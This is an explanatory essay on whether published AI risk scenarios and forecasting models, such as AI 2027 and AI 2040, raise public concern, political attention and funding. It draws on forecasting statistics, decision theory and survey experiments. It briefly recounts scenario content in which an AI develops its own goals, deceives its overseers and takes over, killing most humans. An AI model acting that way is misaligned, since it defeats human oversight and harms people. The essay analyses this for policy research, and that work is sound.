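# How risk scenario models affect public concern and funding for AI risks

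## The claim that publishing many risk models raises concern and funding

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause enormous harm, from mass unemployment to machines that escape human control and kill almost everyone. They publish accounts of how this could happen and estimates of when, partly so that critics can find mistakes. They also hope that readers will take the danger more seriously and that governments and donors will then fund work to reduce it.

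The economist Tyler Cowen, a sceptic, gave an early version of this idea in a 2023 interview, which *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes at length. He said that anyone worried about climate change or COVID can point to many models, which other people may dislike but can inspect and test against data. Cowen had asked well-informed people for a comparable model of AI catastrophe and found none, although people had been discussing the risk for some 20 years.

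Several people who did worry about AI wanted to fill the gap. *Where's the foom?* (2023), whose title uses slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, argued that a good simple model would be more useful than ten more blog posts because governments, lawyers and insurers could work with it. The blogger Trevor Klee wanted a report with consensus models for policymakers to consult. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argued that a rich body of speculative cases can matter more to a decision than one robust case about a very unlikely event. Together, these arguments amount to the claim that publishing many imperfect models and letting everyone criticize them raises public concern, political attention and funding for a risk.

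### Scenarios, forecasting models and ensembles

A risk scenario model is a published scenario, a forecasting model, or a combination of the two, that describes a possible harm. A scenario describes step by step how events could unfold, with or without a probability. The best-known AI example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research during 2027. China steals the company's AI, the race between the two countries gets closer, and staff notice signs that the system has its own goals. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and by 2030 the AI runs nearly everything and kills almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and narrowly succeeds in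 making its AI safe. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a scenario makes the danger feel "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument does.

A forecasting model uses explicit assumptions and calculations to produce numbers about the future, such as a date or a probability. One of the models behind AI 2027 starts from the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes today and doubles every 4.5 months. It would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, after 12 doublings (15 minutes × 2¹² = 1,024 hours), which would take 54 months. With a doubling time of seven months, it would take 84 months. The actual model also assumed that AI would speed up its own development,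 and it repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from a range to produce a spread of dates.

The headline date taken from a spread of forecasts can be the mode, which is the most likely date, or the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If some runs end very late, the median can fall years after the mode. The year in AI 2027's title was close to its authors' mode. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo gave his median as 2028 and recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032.

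An ensemble is a set of models run on the same question and then shown together or combined into one forecast. Climate scientists do this on a large scale. On a small scale, titotal, a pseudonymous critic of AI 2027, drew six curves that all arguably fitted the same data on time horizons. Depending on the curve, AI would overtake the best human programmers in less than a year, in about ten years, or never. titotal endorsed none of them. The spread between the curves reflects model uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right. This spread can be much wider than the range of outcomes that any one model gives.

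Sets of scenarios look similar to sets of risk models but are used for planning. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, combined six major uncertainties about AI into five contrasting narratives for testing policies. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends this method, called scenario planning, as a complement to forecasting. Planners test a strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one predicted future.

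### From publication to money

The claim is that when someone publishes a risk model, people notice it, some of them worry more, some of those come to rank the risk above other problems, and funding increases. Attention, concern, priority and funding are separate outcomes, and each can rise while the next stays the same.

Cowen's response to one model shows that a model can get attention without raising concern. Someone who took up his challenge built a small model in which AI systems at first become safer, then rapidly become less safe once their ability to deceive exceeds humans' ability to oversee them. The builder sent it to Cowen and reported in the comments on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge* that they both agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

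Concern is easier to produce, at least in self-reports. Wilson argues that AI safety needs a mass movement because people in power respond to public pressure. In a pilot that Wilson reports, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These are participants' own accounts of how their views changed, and someone could give both answers truthfully and still vote based on other issues, such as rents and hospitals. Dahlgren notes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in September 2025, but still identifies political will as the bottleneck.

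Even when people agree on a measure, it may not be adopted. Experts have long said that firms that make DNA to order should screen orders for dangerous sequences. This precaution is fairly cheap, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not compulsory when *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cited it as an example of how slowly obvious measures are adopted.

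A hypothetical example shows why the links between publication, concern and funding need separate evidence. Suppose a scenario reaches a million people, one in ten worries more afterwards, one in ten of those comes to put AI first, and one in a hundred of those gives money. That makes 100 donors. A single foundation or finance ministry can outspend all of them, so a model that hardly anyone reads could also move a great deal of money. Advocates try to influence both the public and policymakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. It argues that extinction is the right subject for such meetings but not for building pressure among voters.

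A correct forecast doesn't guarantee influence either. Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the group's top priority was to be correct and its second was to explain its ideas engagingly to a wide audience, with powerful groups perhaps third. One reader replied with the example of Peter Schiff, a broker who had warned of the American housing crash since 2006. When the crash came, television networks booked Schiff constantly, but they lost interest when people decided that his other views were those of a crank.

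Comparing opinion or spending before and after a publication rarely shows whether an AI risk model raised concern or funding, because so much else happens at the same time. The AI Futures Project released its next large scenario, AI 2040, on July 9, 2026, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. On the same day, OpenAI opened its model GPT-5.6 to the public. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* covered both in one issue, along with an open letter about economic disruption from AI. If a poll in August had found more concern than one in June, nobody could have said which of these had caused the increase. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible event such as a disaster that moves a problem up the political agenda, would make the cause even harder to identify.

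Cowen's later conduct is just as hard to interpret. The Cato Institute reported that by 2026 he had joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could displace many workers. In the three years since the interview, forecasters had published models of the kind he had asked for, but AI had also become far more capable, and that may well fully explain why he signed.

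Two research designs avoid part of the problem. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different texts or charts, so differences in their answers must come from what they saw. An event study compares prices or behaviour just before and just after a publication and estimates what would have happened without it. It works best when the publication is a surprise and little else happens that day.

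### Whether to publish a flawed model

AI 2027 included a model that both Cowen's critics and his supporters could dislike. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the forecasting model that identified several errors in the code and write-up. titotal's wider complaint was about the model's popularity. titotal didn't mind speculative fiction, or rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objected to combining the two, presenting the result as rigorous research and promoting it on podcasts, because people then make life decisions based on it. titotal reported having seen this happen, and advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

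This argument depends largely on two claims about readers. The first is that graphs and code make a story more authoritative to people who cannot check them. An experiment could test this by giving some readers the scenario with its technical appendices and others the scenario alone. The second is that readers change their lives as a result and come to regret it. A survey with a follow-up some years later could show whether they do. No experiment can settle how much support a model needs before its authors may promote it. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good fit with existing data, as is usual in physics.

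In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one writer accepted most of the technical criticism but rejected the conclusion, arguing that doing nothing is also a bet on how AI will go, and one most people make without having thought about it. The writer looked for the life decisions in question and found people who had moved into AI safety work, saved more, given to safety organisations, or put off children, doctorates and house purchases. To the writer, these seemed reasonable hedges that people could reverse if AI progress turned out to be slow. That is doubtful for some people who put off having children. The writer also argued that there may be no government plan that works for every timeline, since the best policy for the next five years can differ completely from the best policy for the next thirty. Good models also take time to build and check, the writer added, so they will arrive too late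 if the danger is close.

Some of these premises can be tested too. Researchers can count how many people have changed anything because of AI forecasts, and check whether officials who acted on a forecast lost credibility when it failed. The claim that most people underreact is harder to test because it assumes a view of how large the danger is. titotal was also writing about the few people who rearrange their lives, while the reply was about the many who carry on as before. Both could be right, in which case the argument for publishing depends on how large each group is and how much harm its mistakes do.

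*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published later that year by the model's creators, argues that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. They wrote that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. But someone deciding whether to go to law school, they argued, has to assume something about when AI will transform legal work, and refusing to name a probability only hides that assumption. They agreed with the advice to plan for extreme uncertainty but said it settles little by itself. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to AI company executives who expect the change within a few years, and the two lead to very different plans.

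Others in the debate gave counterexamples to the claim that a poor model is better than none. The economist Paul Samuelson published forecasts in which the Soviet economy overtook the American one. *Growth in a Time of Debt* supported arguments for austerity across Europe until other economists found a spreadsheet error in it. These cases weaken the claim because a number can help justify a policy that would not have won support on intuition alone, but they do not show how often that happens. In a similar debate about policy, a Lawfare reply to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that uncertain risks can justify regulation and that the risk of extinction is not entirely incalculable.

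One defence of early publication is that errors attract criticism that improves the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal and observed that the way to get criticism of this quality is to post a wrong answer at length and then improve it. This happened with AI 2027. It is unclear whether the improved version reached the people who had read the original, but a survey of readers could find out.

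### A request for review before release

A climate researcher who commented on AI 2027 wrote that there was good evidence that scenarios like it can harm readers' mental health. The researcher therefore argued that when authors seek wide publicity, a group of experts, including critics of short AI timelines, should have to be willing to vouch for the work's rigour before publication. Respectable groups in climate science had also published disaster scenarios, the researcher noted, but generally after much more review. As a lighter alternative, the researcher suggested printing experts' comments alongside the report to show lay readers where the main disagreements lie.

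Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised, but that his first duty was to work out what the future might look like and say so clearly. He did not see how sceptics' approval would comfort anyone, and thought it might make matters worse because readers could no longer dismiss the scenario so easily. He added that about a hundred people had commented on drafts, including Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of short timelines, who had liked what he read. He hoped the milder of the two endings had helped readers, and thought that printing sceptics' critiques next to a future scenario was a good idea.

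His objection is strong where it concerns distress, but it doesn't answer the case for rigour. People who comment on a draft can't hold it back as a reviewer can, and lay readers can't see the comments. Outsiders also disagree about what would count as review. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Cowen thought the authors should have submitted AI 2027 to a journal, Mowshowitz held that the public argument was the peer review, and Marcus had come to describe the work as narrative posing as a forecast.

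### Testing models and testing policies

Stress-testing a model means trying to break it, unlike a bank stress test, in which regulators ask whether a bank would survive an imagined recession. The tester changes one assumption at a time and watches the result. If the forecast date barely moves when an input changes a millionfold, something else in the model determines the date. The tester also runs the model backwards to see whether it reproduces what has already happened, and invites outsiders with no stake in the result to test it. The AI Futures Project offered bounties for this and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that the corrections and improvements moved the median date for an AI that outdoes the best human programmers from August 2027 to November 2029, on Lifland's inputs. The probability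 of reaching that point by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that anyone recommending a policy test it by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every government and company is following its own incentives. One of its examples is legal liability for AI developers. A liability law may have prevented some risky products earlier on, but it does not help a company decide what to do when it doubts whether its newest system is safe and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The group found a gap in its own plans in the same way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, realised that the technology for verifying a robust agreement mostly did not exist yet, and added a crash programme for verification to an earlier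 chapter.

Scenario scrutiny can show that a policy makes no sense even in the future its supporters expect, but a stress test is needed to assess whether that future is likely. The terms are easy to confuse because think tanks also speak of stress-testing policies. The European group CFG does so in *The future of AI*, which presents five scenarios ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

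This work produced AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Timewell, its authors give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening and consider a race at full speed the most likely course, at 25 to 50%. Such low odds would discredit the plan as a forecast, but not as a recommendation. The AI Futures Project also warns that people who write out a future in great detail may overestimate its likelihood, because they can picture it more easily than futures they never wrote down.

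## Reasons to expect more models to raise concern, or to lower it

The AI Futures Project's warning that people overrate futures they can picture fits psychological findings dating back to the 1970s. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked some students before the 1976 American election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found a similar effect in 1982 when they asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Imagining also affected whether people later complied with a request, so it may change behaviour as well as estimates.

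The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* tested this on mock jurors in a murder case, who gave more weight to the defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so a scenario gives most readers an example they didn't have.

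More examples aren't always more persuasive, however. In another experiment, people who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive then rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall twelve times they had been unassertive. Recalling twelve was hard, and the first group seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that they weren't very assertive. Similarly, someone who struggles to follow a dozen complicated routes to catastrophe might end up less worried than someone who reads one clear story. This is only a guess, since remembering one's own past is different from reading a forecast.

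### Why added detail persuades

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people break this rule when they judge forecasts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average was higher, at 3.1%, even though the first group's question included any such flood.

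Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance of a big enough earthquake, and that one such earthquake in ten would cause a flood on this scale. The chance of a flood caused by an earthquake is then 1%. Hurricanes and burst dams can cause such floods too, so the chance of a flood from any cause must be higher than 1%. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversed answers by suggesting that people naturally ask how likely a flood would be after an earthquake, which here is 10%, and then don't lower that number enough.

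Experts also judged a more detailed scenario to be more likely than one of its parts. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, one group of professional analysts put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations at 0.47%. Each participant in these experiments saw only one version. Most people who read a scenario are likewise never asked how likely the outcome is on its own.

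People seem to overestimate the probability of combined events largely because they see a causal link between them. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% wrongly chose the second. Only 29% made this error when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was possible, but highly misleading as the main way of estimating its probability.

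They also noted a bias in the other direction, which is that stories favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose there are ten separate routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. The total risk is 10%. Someone who reads about one route and puts it at 3% overestimates it threefold, but if they never think of the other nine, they still underestimate the total. Publishing scenarios for all ten would fix the omission, but it could also raise the reader's estimate of the total to 30% if they overestimated every route by as much as the first.

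### How much another model adds

Forecasters have a statistical reason for wanting several models, which is that errors partly cancel when they are averaged. Suppose n forecasts are right on average, each has an error variance of s² (the average squared error), and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their sum has n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

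s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If the errors are unrelated, r is zero and the variance falls to 0.2s² with five models and 0.05s² with twenty. If r is 0.6, the variance falls to 0.68s² with five models and 0.62s² with twenty, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6s². With only two models whose errors are unrelated, the variance would be 0.5s², which is lower than with twenty models when r is 0.6.

If each model's date for some AI milestone has a typical error of ten years, averaging five of the correlated models reduces the error to about 8.2 years, and averaging twenty reduces it to about 7.9. AI forecasts that extend the same trend in time horizons probably have correlated errors, because errors in the data affect them all. A model built on different evidence, such as electricity supply or how quickly firms adopt new tools, could improve the average more than another model fitted to the same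 data, even if it were somewhat less accurate on its own.

The formula also applies to criticism. If critics reduced the error variance of each of the five models by a tenth, the variance of the average would fall to 0.61s², slightly lower than if fifteen more models were added. This supports the original claim's point about open criticism more than its point about the number of models.

None of this makes a risk look larger. Twenty models that agree on a very small probability should reassure people. But readers may not think about correlation. Someone who assumed the twenty models were independent would expect their average to be off by only about 2.2 years, and would be far too confident in it. Experiments with charts of several forecasts can test whether people treat similar forecasts as separate confirmations.

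### When models disagree

Suppose two equally trusted models give a 1% and a 19% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, and a programme would eliminate the risk. Someone who goes by expected value takes the average, 10%, and would pay up to $10 billion for the programme. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for people who don't trust any single set of probabilities, which is to judge each option by its worst expected result under any plausible model. Someone who follows this rule acts on the 19% figure and would pay up to $19 billion. If both models had given 10%, both people would pay up to $10 billion.

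Under the worst-case rule, adding a model of the danger can raise the estimate officials act on but can't lower it, as long as the old models stay on the list. A third model at 4% would lower the average to 8% but leave the worst case at 19%. Someone who wants officials to spend more might therefore welcome even models with low estimates, provided that the officials are cautious and don't drop the most alarming model.

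People tend to prefer known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Heal and Millner (2015) object to the usual practice of combining climate models into one probability distribution, because the decision-maker's lack of confidence in the models then has no effect on the choice. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) found that preferences about uncertainty affected the ranking of climate policies as much as the discount rate, which sets how much future costs count today.

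*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, by Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, works out when disagreement between models should lead a government to cut emissions further. The decision-maker in their analysis assesses the future separately under each model, then combines the results, giving extra weight to the pessimistic ones. The worst-case rule is the extreme version of this. The answer depends mostly on whether the models come closer together as emissions fall. If they do, cutting emissions reduces uncertainty as well as danger, which gives a decision-maker who dislikes both a second reason to act.

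Berger and colleagues tested this condition with earlier interviews in which climate scientists estimated the chance that the main Atlantic current system would collapse. For 2°C of warming by 2100, four experts gave a chance of at least 5%. For 6°C, two gave 90%, while three others gave zero at every level of warming. The estimates were much closer together at low levels of warming, so the condition held. They then added the collapse to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, and assumed it would cost 20% of GDP.

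| Attitude to risk and to model uncertainty | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 |
|---|---|
| Neutral to both | 13% |
| Mildly averse to both | 15% |
| Mildly averse to risk, strongly averse to model uncertainty | 19% |
| Strongly averse to risk, mildly averse to model uncertainty | 32% |
| Strongly averse to both | 42% |

The cuts are relative to a version of DICE without a catastrophe. Including the catastrophe accounts for 13 points, and strong aversion to model uncertainty adds about four to the mild case. If this carries over to other risks, including a danger in the calculation at all could matter more than how much the models disagree about it. The effect of this aversion depends heavily on the assumed damage, though. Compared with no aversion, strong aversion raised abatement by only 1.3% when the assumed loss was 10% of GDP, but by almost 20% when the loss was 30%. The calculations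 also assume a consistent planner, and finance ministries may behave quite differently.

Ambiguity aversion can also reduce spending. Berger and colleagues prove that if models disagree more as a government does more, a government with a constant aversion to ambiguity does less than one that averages the models. In the example of the $100 billion catastrophe, suppose that both models now put its chance at 10%, but one predicts that the programme would remove the risk and the other that it would achieve nothing. On average, the programme removes five percentage points of risk and is worth $5 billion. Under the worst-case rule it is worth nothing, because in the worst case it achieves nothing.

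If experts disagree equally whatever the government does, the result depends on how the planner's dislike of ambiguity changes as prospects improve. The planner cuts emissions more than one who averages the experts' views if that dislike fades, and less if it grows. This effect was very small when Berger and colleagues isolated it using an artificial set of experts.

A cautious funder should spend more on AI safety research if the models disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is but agree that the research would help. If the most pessimistic models also imply that no affordable research would help, the same caution is a reason to hold back, or to spend the money on something else, such as slowing development. A funder can't tell which case applies from models of the danger alone, and most published AI scenarios cover how things go wrong in more detail than what a given sum of money would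 change.

### Competition for attention

Even a persuasive model may raise little concern if it comes out when people are thinking about something else. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public interest in a problem typically goes through five stages. In the first, the problem exists but few people notice it. In the second, something alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd and the photograph of a drowned child as recent examples of such events. In the third stage people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth their interest declines. In the fifth, the problem moves into a "twilight realm of lesser attention" (Downs, quoted in Cahn).

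Downs based this cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it against 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its earlier level, since agencies have staff and budgets and don't close when press coverage declines. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards.

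So a short burst of concern might produce lasting funding if it leaves an organisation behind. The evidence is indirect, because Peters and Hogwood counted organisations, not money. The whole federal government also grew over those decades, which could account for some of the difference.

A problem can also reach the second stage without a disaster. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, credit a low-budget documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*, with bringing global warming into the mainstream of American politics in 2007 after decades of neglect. The film was essentially a slide show about climate science, so it is an encouraging precedent for people who publish risk models. But it is only one of many films, and those that changed nothing are less likely to be written about.

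The political scientist John Kingdon thought that policy changes when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. This window of opportunity may close quickly. A focusing event can open one, but Kingdon thought that it rarely does so alone and usually strengthens a worry people already have. Attention without a proposal achieves little. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of American immigration, which has had plenty of attention, but partisan division has left few reforms with a chance of support from both parties.

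Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters affect political agendas, defined focusing events partly as events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Officials then have no head start, and groups that want change can use the event before anyone has agreed on what it means. On this view, a risk model might have little effect when it is published but a large one years later, when an accident makes people look for an explanation and a plan. A poll taken the month after publication would not capture that later effect.

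### Whether worry runs out

Concern about one risk may also reduce concern about others. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry, a term the Association for Psychological Science credits to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer in 1991. Weber (2006) describes a test in which Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a seasonal forecast of bad weather. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. A published risk model might have a similar effect. However, the farmers were working through an exercise, and their worry about politics might have faded the second time even without the forecast.

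Weber also warns of a "single action bias", in which worried people tend to do one thing about a risk and then stop, perhaps because acting relieves the worry. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to have crop insurance, though they may just have needed it less. If the bias is real, a reader frightened by an AI scenario might sign an open letter and then feel no need to do more.

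The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test of the finite pool of worry, and the results went largely against it. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, where attention to climate change fell during the pandemic but worry about it did not.

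One of the British results gives some reason to doubt that publishing more models will raise concern. People who had heard about the youth climate strikes, the Australian wildfires or melting glaciers had not changed their view of how serious climate change was any more than people who hadn't. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people, which news can't remove or increase much. AI is a newer worry, so opinions about it may be easier to change in either direction.

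Worry about one risk might increase worry about another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, the odds of being highly rather than slightly worried about extreme weather were 2.35 times the odds among people it had affected relatively little. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that the war caused the extra worry, and anxious people may give high answers to both questions. Other studies they review found competition between crises, including one in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. In June 2026 *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* still described the evidence as mixed.

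Attention seems more limited than worry, and money is more strictly limited than either. A foundation's staff can worry about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI all at once, but money spent on one is unavailable for the others unless the total grows. Warnings about extinction may still draw concern away from the present harms of AI, and testing this would require experiments on AI warnings themselves.

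### Predictions that evidence could separate

These theories predict different reactions to the same publication. Suppose one group of readers sees two models that put a risk at 9% and 11%, and another group sees two that put it at 1% and 19%. If ambiguity aversion drives their response, the second group should support more spending, at least when everyone agrees that the spending would work. If readers take disagreement to mean that nobody knows anything, the second group should support less. If readers average the estimates, both groups should support the same amount, because each pair averages 10%.

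Ten scenarios may affect concern differently from one, depending on how readers judge risk. If people worry more about risks they can easily imagine, the first vivid scenario should have most of the effect, and adding many that are hard to imagine could reduce concern. Readers who treat each model as independent evidence should become more convinced with each one, even if all ten share the same assumptions. Readers who notice the shared assumptions should change their views little after the first few, and should respond more to a model based on different evidence.

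Downs's theory of attention implies that concern should rise and then fall back within a few years, and that any lasting effect should show up in organisations and budgets. If Kingdon and Birkland are right, models should have the most effect after an accident, especially where someone has already attached a proposal to them. If the pool of worry is finite, a scenario that makes readers more worried about AI should make them less worried about something else.

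## Experiments on how forecasts and warnings about AI change opinion

The simplest way to find out whether a warning worries people is to ask them, as Wilson did in the pilot in which most participants said they had become more concerned about AI. But people may misjudge how much a text has changed their minds, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Survey experiments avoid part of this problem because participants don't have to report how their own views changed.

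### Whether an earlier date worries people more

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected "transformative AI", which could replace workers from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

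According to Menon and Zhang's abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for these policies. Together, the three forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

News summaries disagree about which date worried people most. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the abstract, and then reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one, but this doesn't follow from 2060 being the only significant result. Suppose the 2026 forecast raised worry by 0.10 points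 and the 2060 forecast by 0.15, and that any effect below 0.12 could be chance. Only the 2060 effect would be significant, but the 0.05 difference between them could still be chance. The safest reading is that hearing any forecast raised worry a little, and that moving the date by 34 years made no clear difference.

With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), so it would probably have detected a big effect of the date.

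Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than 2026. If so, forecasters who expect powerful AI soon have to convince readers of the date before it can alarm them. AI has improved a lot since March 2024, so near dates may sound less far-fetched now.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on warnings about AI catastrophe, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, either about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite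 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not tone.

On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, which Hoes and Gilardi also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and it was not significant after they adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of those 69 effects existed, testing them at the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four significant results on average.

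Respondents rated how likely AI was to cause a given harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi describe the higher ratings as increased concern, but someone could give a higher rating without becoming more worried.

The main purpose of the experiments was to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, the opposite of a distraction effect. Perhaps any alarming news makes AI seem more powerful, in which case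 part of the 0.28-point rise had little to do with catastrophe as such.

These experiments also give little support to the finite pool of worry, the idea that concern about one risk reduces concern about others. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

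### From opinions to signatures

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, so they probably read it more carefully than most people read the news.

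In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The statements changed those shares as follows:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

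The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits only the results for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to a published warning, increased people's desire for government action but did not significantly change their willingness to ask for it. The balanced statement increased the desire for action but reduced the willingness to ask. Perhaps people who hear that nobody knows what will happen want politicians to deal with it, but see less reason to put their own names to a demand.

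During the survey, about 43% of the whole sample chose a petition they said they would sign, but only around 3% signed on the website. The polling company allowed the link to the website only at the end of the survey, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how the statements affected intentions but not signing.

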